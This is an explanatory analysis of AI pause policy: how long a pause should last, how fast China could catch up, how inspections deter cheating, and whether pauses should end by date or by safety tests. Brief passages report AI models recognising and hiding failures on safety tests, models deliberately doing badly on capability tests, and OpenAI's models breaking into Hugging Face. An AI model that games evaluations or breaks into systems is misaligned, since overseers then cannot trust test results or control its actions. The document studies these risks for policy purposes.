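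The table gives the resulting waits for a starting risk of 20 percent, a background risk of 0.1 percent and today's death rate of 0.75 percent a year.

| r | Only people now alive | Compromise | Only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5 years | 17 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 6.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 5 | 1.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, the compromise waits would be about 6, 4 and 0.9 years.

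People alive today would lose little from a longer pause. With r = 0.5 and today's death rate, waiting 9.2 years instead of 5.4 would lower their life expectancy by about 1.4 percent, from 1,332 years to 1,313. Even at Bostrom's higher death rate, a 9.2-year wait would give them a life expectancy of 1,118 years, almost exactly what they would get from an immediate launch. Most of the loss would fall on the old and the sick.

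Faster safety research narrows the disagreement between the two views from almost 20 years at r = 0.1 to a few months at r = 5. People who hold either view therefore have reason to spend heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

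## How long a pause can last before a rival catches up

The best pause lengths in the last two sections range from a few months to several decades, and all of them assume that whoever chooses the length can make everyone else pause too. A country that pauses alone can't do that, so its rivals keep training, and once they catch up, extending the pause no longer delays stronger models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

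### How large the American lead is

Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. The AI Futures Project's range is four to eight months. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said six to nine. Amodei wrote in a November essay that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

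The true lead may be longer, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American developers often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. People also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes China as continuously narrowing it. Qian replies that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, and thinks many Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

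All these figures describe the gap while both countries train at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government considering a slowdown needs to know what the gap would become if the United States slowed. They separate the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, researchers and data from what those developers get from the United States through means such as chip smuggling, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

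ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk suspects that copying in the wider sense helps them more, because a lab that waits a few months can also buy training data and practice environments far more cheaply.

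American companies are trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. It still expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. Hiding the reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers can still see the code and the steps a model took, and can test the result.

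### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long China would take to catch up with the US if the US paused. In the model, China advances through its own research and by copying the US. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, while China's own research continues.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with copying supplying 80 percent of its progress. When the leader stops, the follower at first closes the gap at its old speed. Halfway there, copying contributes half as much as before, and the follower moves at 60 percent of its old speed. Just before it draws level, it has only its own research, at 20 percent. If its research speed stays constant, it catches up in

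T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2 percent, T is 12 months, twice the lead.

Gan didn't measure how much China copies but inferred it from two AI Futures Project judgments, a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that depends less on copying catches up faster from the same starting point.

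The table lists Gan's cases. The second column squares the first, because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's compute that would produce it | Share of progress from copying | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 61% | 9.1 |
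| 0.42 | 18% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 0.71 | 50% | none | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 100% | none | 4.4 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to close a six-month lag, because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had when it did.

The one-year estimate therefore assumes that Chinese research is as weak as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Published estimates of China's share are higher. A ratio of 16 to one gives China about 6 percent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national ratio at nine to one, or 11 percent. Parrack also thinks a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would give the Chinese lab 29 percent. In Gan's table, those shares correspond to catch-up times of roughly seven to nine months. A full year looks optimistic unless the United States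 makes copying harder. Gan finds that halving the rate of copying would add 2.9 months to the 12, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3.

A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which takes a little under 1 percent of the leader's compute. If the leader uses only half a percent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. Even a leader that stays ahead has less time to react as the gap shrinks.

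### Domestic rules while a rival keeps racing

Some rules that make one country's AI safer make the world less safe if its rival ignores them. Gan adds a racing follower to the risk model described earlier, with safety research half as productive as the leader's. At full speed, the leader's own risk of catastrophe is 75 percent and the world's is 80 percent. A monthly risk ceiling cuts the leader's risk to 65 percent but raises the world's to 97 percent. A lag on the models used for research cuts the leader's risk to 68 percent but raises the world's to 87 percent.

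Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then has time to build equally dangerous models with weaker safety knowledge. The last column of the table drops Gan's assumption that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other, for instance by defensive action.

| Leader's policy | World risk | Part that comes from the follower | World risk if the follower also finishes takeoff |
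|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moves to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

An early pause works well because the leader uses its lead to work on safety while models are still relatively weak. But nearly all the benefit depends on whether the leader can make the follower safe afterwards. If it can't, a year's pause lowers the world's risk by only five percentage points. Sharing safety research would help in that case, because the risk after the pause falls from 94 to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety.

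These results count against the AI Futures Project's August preference for a risk ceiling over limits on research compute, at least while China races. The group has since moved toward such limits, and Lifland now prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research to rules that block models when safety lags behind capability.

### Whether pausing alone would cost the lead

The AI Futures Project thinks a pause could even increase the American lead when AI reaches superhuman levels. American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government's spies, so a race could end with China getting superhuman AI just after the United States does. Pausing while improving security might prevent that. Parrack also calls the lead illusory if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing a model. Gan's equations leave out sudden theft because copying in them is gradual. If theft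 is likely, the limit on a unilateral pause may be much shorter than 12 months, and the first months are best spent on security.

Parrack also doubts that going slower would lose much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and steadier work might have avoided some of them. ChinaTalk makes the related point that if copying gives China six months of progress and American companies hold back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

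The AI Futures Project thinks China might also choose to slow down if the United States paused, because it too wants AI development to be safe. Lifland wants to pause before negotiating partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan depends on officials noticing in time that the lead is disappearing, but the uncertainty about how long China would take to catch up is almost as large as the lead.

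Qian expects that American officials will never feel far enough ahead to slow down. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a few months' lead in AI decides little, a country can pause for longer than its lead without disaster. Anthropic disagrees and holds that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence in this view to religious dogma.

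### How long a mutual pause can hold

A pause that both countries join keeps the gap between them fixed. In Gan's model, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a world risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent from an American pause of the same length. But a mutual pause can continue for longer, and the risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36, again assuming that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the 24-month figure is 79 percent.

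The danger is that one side cheats. Both countries' compute keeps growing during a pause, so even if the gap in capability stays the same, a secret programme that starts later has more chips and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, while one that starts after two years needs 5.74 months. The other side has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

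Gan uses a simple game to work out when inspections stop being worthwhile. Each government can pause or secretly advance, and each outcome has a value in arbitrary units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Government advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The values come from assumptions that Gan chose for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each government. Control over the technology is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead and the other does not respond. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

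Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts, and one who isn't gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). The less time it takes to catch up, the more inspectors have to do each month to keep that chance at 32 percent. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

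The rows for months 36 and 48 put those dates into Gan's equations for a longer pause.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |
| 36 | 3.5 | 2.9 | No |
| 48 | 2.0 | 5.1 | No |

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which both governments would rather race than pay for inspections. If they also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the mutual pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation holds through month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a government that cheats to catch up before it. If monitoring costs twice as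 much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

Cooperation can end sooner under other assumptions. It ends at month 10.9 if the other side needs two months to restart its programme, and at month 12.4 if the leader could also cheat and win by gaining a year's worth of full-speed progress. If the leader and follower have equal compute and are six months apart, cooperation never begins at the baseline monitoring cost.

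A 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is a weak guarantee, because a government that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Even if both sides spent their whole gain of 1.5 on inspections at the start, the chance would rise only to about 49 percent. Governments that care more about security than average results would probably want better odds, which they can't get in this example.

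The values in Gan's game also imply a lower risk than the same paper's takeoff model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the race carries a much lower risk, cooperation is worth less and hardly lasts at all.

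The game also counts a follower as the winner once it passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes it, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first because the follower's own research is much slower. If finishing first is what matters, the cheating gains the follower nothing, and the agreement is safer than the dates suggest. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting foreign inspectors into data centres, a kind of risk that has made arms control rare. On the other hand, the game covers only one round of decisions, and governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more reason to keep it.

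### What a five-year pause would need

The pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* lasts about five years, three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Under Gan's equations, a five-year agreement would hold until about month 37 if monitoring cost half as much, and until about month 42 if matched safety research were added. For the agreement to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the assumed amount.

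The planners are more hopeful because they assume cheating on a smaller scale. Gan assumes that a country secretly runs its whole national research programme on a growing stock of chips, while the planners assume that it has only the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss. Suppose two equal countries pause, and one starts a secret programme with 1.5 percent of the compute of a full-speed one. By Gan's equations, if its stock of chips never grows, it needs almost 12 years to make the progress a full-speed programme makes in one. If the stock doubles every six months, it needs a little over three years. A whole national programme that broke out in the fourth year of the pause would need about a month.

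A five-year pause is plausible if inspectors can find nearly all the chips and keep new ones out of hidden sites. The two countries could stop adding chips, which would keep the response time from shrinking, but Plan A allows many more data centres. They could also lower the capability ceiling. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise keep everyone a set number of years away from dangerous models, though this might mean deleting some that already exist.

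None of these measures would stop a breakthrough in algorithms. When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one commenter asked how a deal could survive once both governments knew an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could then secretly run such systems on a small number of chips, and the deal would last only if both feared the result enough to hold back.

### What the two governments have said

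Neither the US nor the Chinese government has backed a joint pause. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China dismissed Amodei's appeal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the appeal an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

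When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, however, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). He relied instead on a voluntary accord with six American technology executives, which provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but no delay in training (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

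Most people who want a full pause want China to join it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks mainly for an enforced treaty that China would also sign. Amodei would start with narrower deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later add a shared speed limit on AI that improves itself. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be very hard to verify, according to The Indian Express.

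Amodei wants the United States to first widen its lead over the next three to five years, to give both sides more room to negotiate. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI may have fully automated coding by then. A wider lead would give the United States more time to respond to a secret advance, but it could also make China less willing to keep a deal. In Gan's game, a follower that expects to lose a race gains less from a mutual pause and more from cheating. If a race would give the leader 55 percent of the control instead of 50, cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60 percent, it ends within three months.

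## Ending a pause: a fixed date or a test of safety

A government that orders a pause has to decide how the pause will end. If it sets a date, companies know how long they must wait, but nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be when training resumes. It could instead set a restart condition, something that developers must show or governments must agree on before training resumes. That limits the danger but leaves the length of the pause open.

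Whether a fixed date or a safety test looks better depends on how fast safety research reduces risk. Suppose that the next generation of models, if trained today, would carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that research lowers this risk at a constant rate r. The table compares a three-year pause with one that lasts until the risk has fallen to 4 percent.

| r | Fall in risk per year | Risk after a three-year pause | Time until the risk is 4% |
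|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 18.8% | 80 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 14.8% | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.5% | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 63% | 1.0% | 1.6 years |

At r = 0.5 the two rules give almost the same pause. If research is much slower, the three-year pause ends while most of the danger remains, and the restart condition keeps training stopped for decades. A government could add a maximum length, such as ten years, but it would matter only when research was slow. With a ten-year maximum, training would restart at a risk of about 7 percent if r = 0.1 and 16 percent if r = 0.02.

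The table also treats the risk as known, but officials would have to infer it from evidence. A restart condition is therefore only as reliable as the tests it uses.

### Bostrom's model with safety tests

Bostrom adds tests to his model of a pause between building AGI and deploying it. At first, the decision-makers consider it equally likely that the new AGI has a 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety research then lowers the risk, whatever it is. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its risk at that moment.

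By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the lower values become more likely and the average drops to about 24 percent. If it fails, the average rises to about 64 percent. At any point, the decision-makers can launch or keep working.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, if ordinary research removes 5 percent of the risk a year, safety tests come roughly 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years and 6 years after AGI exists. A failed test late in the pause can therefore mean waiting years for the next one.

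The table compares the best single launch date without tests to the best plan with them. Waits count from the arrival of AGI.

| AGI arrives | Ordinary safety progress | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Now | 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
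| In 5 years | 5% a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| In 5 years | 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| In 10 years | 10% a year | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Tests often lengthen the wait and lower the risk. In the second row, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk by 1.5 points, but the plan is still better overall because people get the benefits sooner. The gains are small, at most 3.6 percent on the model's measure of well-being. Bostrom says this is partly because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive.

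The averages hide large differences between systems. In the first row, the best fixed date is 3.9 years after AGI for every system. With tests, a system whose risk started at 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, one that started at 50 percent after 4.9 years, and one that started at 99 percent after 8.9 years. Nobody could set those dates in advance, because nobody knows then which kind of system they have. Bostrom therefore argues that people should choose a rule of launching only when the evidence looks good enough.

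Ending a pause on the basis of safety tests requires reliable tests. If a dangerous system could recognize tests, as GPT-6 Astra often did, and hide half of its failures, a pass on Bostrom's first test would lower the estimated risk only from 40 percent to about 34 percent. Officials who didn't know about the hidden failures would put it at 24 percent. Bostrom also warns that tests are of little use unless decision-makers act on the results.

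### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a deadline that prevents rivals from catching up. Gan works out the conditions under which the government can guarantee both without knowing how productive safety research will be.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without any safety knowledge, the model at the end of takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months, however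 it arranges the work.

The 18-month takeoff and the 12-month delay together allow 30 months, which is enough at the fitted productivity. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can keep both promises. For any deadline of L months, the lowest productivity that could work is

17.2 / (18 + L).

| Longest delay allowed | Lowest productivity that could work, relative to the fitted value |
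|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.72 |
| 9 months | 0.64 |
| 12 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 0.41 |
| 60 months | 0.22 |

A looser ceiling also helps. Doubling it saves one halving, or 2.9 months, and lowers the figure for a 12-month deadline to 0.47.

A lab that used all its compute for safety would never build the final model, so a real policy needs higher productivity than such a lab would. Under Gan's most cautious policy, the lab does only safety research for a year and then repeats its full-speed path. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher partly because moving to stronger models adds step hazard, which takes one more halving to offset. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, it is unknown whether some other policy would work. If half of what researchers learn early on loses its value as models change, even the fitted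 productivity is too low for Gan's most cautious policy.

A government that can guarantee only an end date or a ceiling on risk has to decide which matters more. If it keeps the ceiling and safety research turns out half as productive as expected, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. At a quarter of the expected productivity, it grows to 52 months. Rules that fix compute shares, or the age of the models that companies use for research, leave the end date unchanged but let the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points.

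Total risk can be high even if the hazard never exceeds its ceiling. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's policy, the chance is 8 percent at the lowest productivity the policy can tolerate, because the hazard stays below the ceiling until the last moment. A government concerned with total risk could limit cumulative hazard instead, though it would face the same problem with the deadline.

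Officials could make both promises only if they had evidence that productivity was above some minimum, and nobody has measured it.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

Governments could also avoid a single restart decision by limiting how far AI may advance in each period and changing the limit as they learn more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that such an adaptive cap gives the best worst-case guarantee.

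In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn by scaling it up, which is risky because they can't reverse the scaling, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. A company controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the government does. The company is also more willing to gamble, either because it keeps more of the gains or because others bear more of the harm.

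The government works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and makes that path the cap. The company may go slower without penalty but not faster. Society does at least as well as it would under the government's own plan, whatever the company knows. A company that likes risk more than society does will go slower than the cap only if waiting looks valuable even to it, and in those cases society gains from the delay too.

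Of the rules that offer this guarantee, only the adaptive cap would never give a government reason to abandon it later. Officials who had promised to end a pause on a certain date might learn before then that the models were safer or more dangerous than they had thought, and want to change the date. Companies that expected this could change their pace to influence the new date.

A pause is a period in which the cap does not rise, so the result favours ending a pause on evidence. But the model includes no rival country, assumes perfect enforcement, and ignores the possibility that a company might distort the government's evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They call the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026,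 a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Who decides, and how companies could game the decision

The proposals differ in who judges whether work may resume, and in what happens if the judges reach no decision.

| Proposal | Who judges | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | The wait ends |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency | The wait ends |
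| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | A council that starts with the United States and China | The ban continues |
| Risk ceiling by the AI Futures Project | Several outside assessors | The average of their estimates decides |

Under Amodei's proposal, the agency has to find a reason to extend the wait. An agency with too few experts would probably let most waits expire. Companies could avoid some waits by making many small improvements, so that no model counted as significantly more capable than the last. An agency without a clear standard could keep extending the wait, so a law would need to state what evidence justifies an extension.

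Scher and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume training. They suggest that governments might lift the ban once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field, experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and there are strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. A single, globally monitored project would then continue the work cautiously. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and the exact terms are still open.

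Governments could manipulate these conditions more easily than companies. The United States and China might agree to lift the ban for political reasons, whatever scientists thought. If lifting it required both countries to agree, either could also keep it in place to protect an advantage in another field. Expert agreement is a weak test because governments and companies hire and fund many of the experts. The ban would also stop researchers from building the stronger models they would need to show that their safety methods worked.

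Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely. Pause AI also sets no fixed length. It wants a halt until people know how to build AI safely and keep it under democratic control.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last much longer, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could end a long ban early if they decided a shorter one was enough.

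The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best rule in the long run, but it doesn't recommend starting with one. Under such a ceiling, outside groups with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk a company would create over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Since the estimates are judgments, nobody could prove that they were biased. METR's current assessments contain no numerical estimates of risk.

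The group would therefore begin with a simple pause, then move to fixed compute shares or a limit on the models that companies use for research, while assessors gain experience. Auditors can check what chips are doing more easily than they can assess how dangerous a company is. Companies could still cheat, for instance by disguising capability research as safety research. The group would discourage this by making companies publish the results, so that competitors would share the benefit. Companies might also train models to do badly on capability tests, but the group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks.

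Even if the assessors were honest, the group's example ceiling of 1 percent a month would be very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### How earlier research pauses ended

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants let most of the work resume with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment, but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits.

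In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop work on versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that might spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but did not end the pause until January 2013, when some governments had decided on the conditions for such work. Researchers with American funding had to wait longer because the US government had not finished its rules.

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It set no end date, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after health officials had adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects.

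These pauses ended once scientists or officials had agreed on rules for the research, not because anyone had proved it safe. The only pause with a fixed length lasted six times as long as planned. That suggests a pause on AI training could easily overrun if governments started writing the rules for a restart only after the pause began.

The comparison has limits. Only a few laboratories did this research, public funders paid for much of it, and a delay of a few months did not threaten anyone's business. AI companies would have far more money at stake and would push much harder to restart.

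### Ending too early and never ending

Restarting training too soon could cause an irreversible catastrophe, whereas governments can still end a pause that has gone on too long, though people lose the benefits of AI in the meantime. This is a reason to err on the side of a longer pause, unless the pause is likely to become permanent or to do serious damage while it lasts.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do damage. Badly written rules could slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers, and paperwork could crowd out safety research. Development could move to less careful companies or to countries that refuse to cooperate. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Even campaigning for a pause could backfire. If governments ignored the campaign and no catastrophe happened, people who had warned of one would lose credibility. Companies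 might also unite in their own defense and sideline safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn to violence.

How a pause ends depends partly on who started it. A leading company that stops alone will probably resume when a competitor catches up, so its pause is unlikely to become permanent. A government moratorium can outlast its purpose. Bostrom thinks this is less likely when officials adopt it for practical reasons than when it grows out of a political movement against AI. He suggests a law allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but expects officials to have trouble defining the standards precisely enough.

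Bostrom also describes a more limited deal for a close race. The United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a set time and use it to work on critical safety problems, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. A set end date would make it harder for the deal to become a permanent ban, but training could resume before researchers had solved the problems.

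A ban also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Their proposed treaty would let people keep up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. After three years of progress at that rate, those 16 chips could do work that now takes more than 400. A single discovery can also speed up this progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress.

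Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research for this reason, but they admit that the treaty could still fail. Leaders might have to choose between lifting the ban to build superintelligence themselves and risking that a secret project would build it first. The ban could then end before the conditions for lifting it were met.
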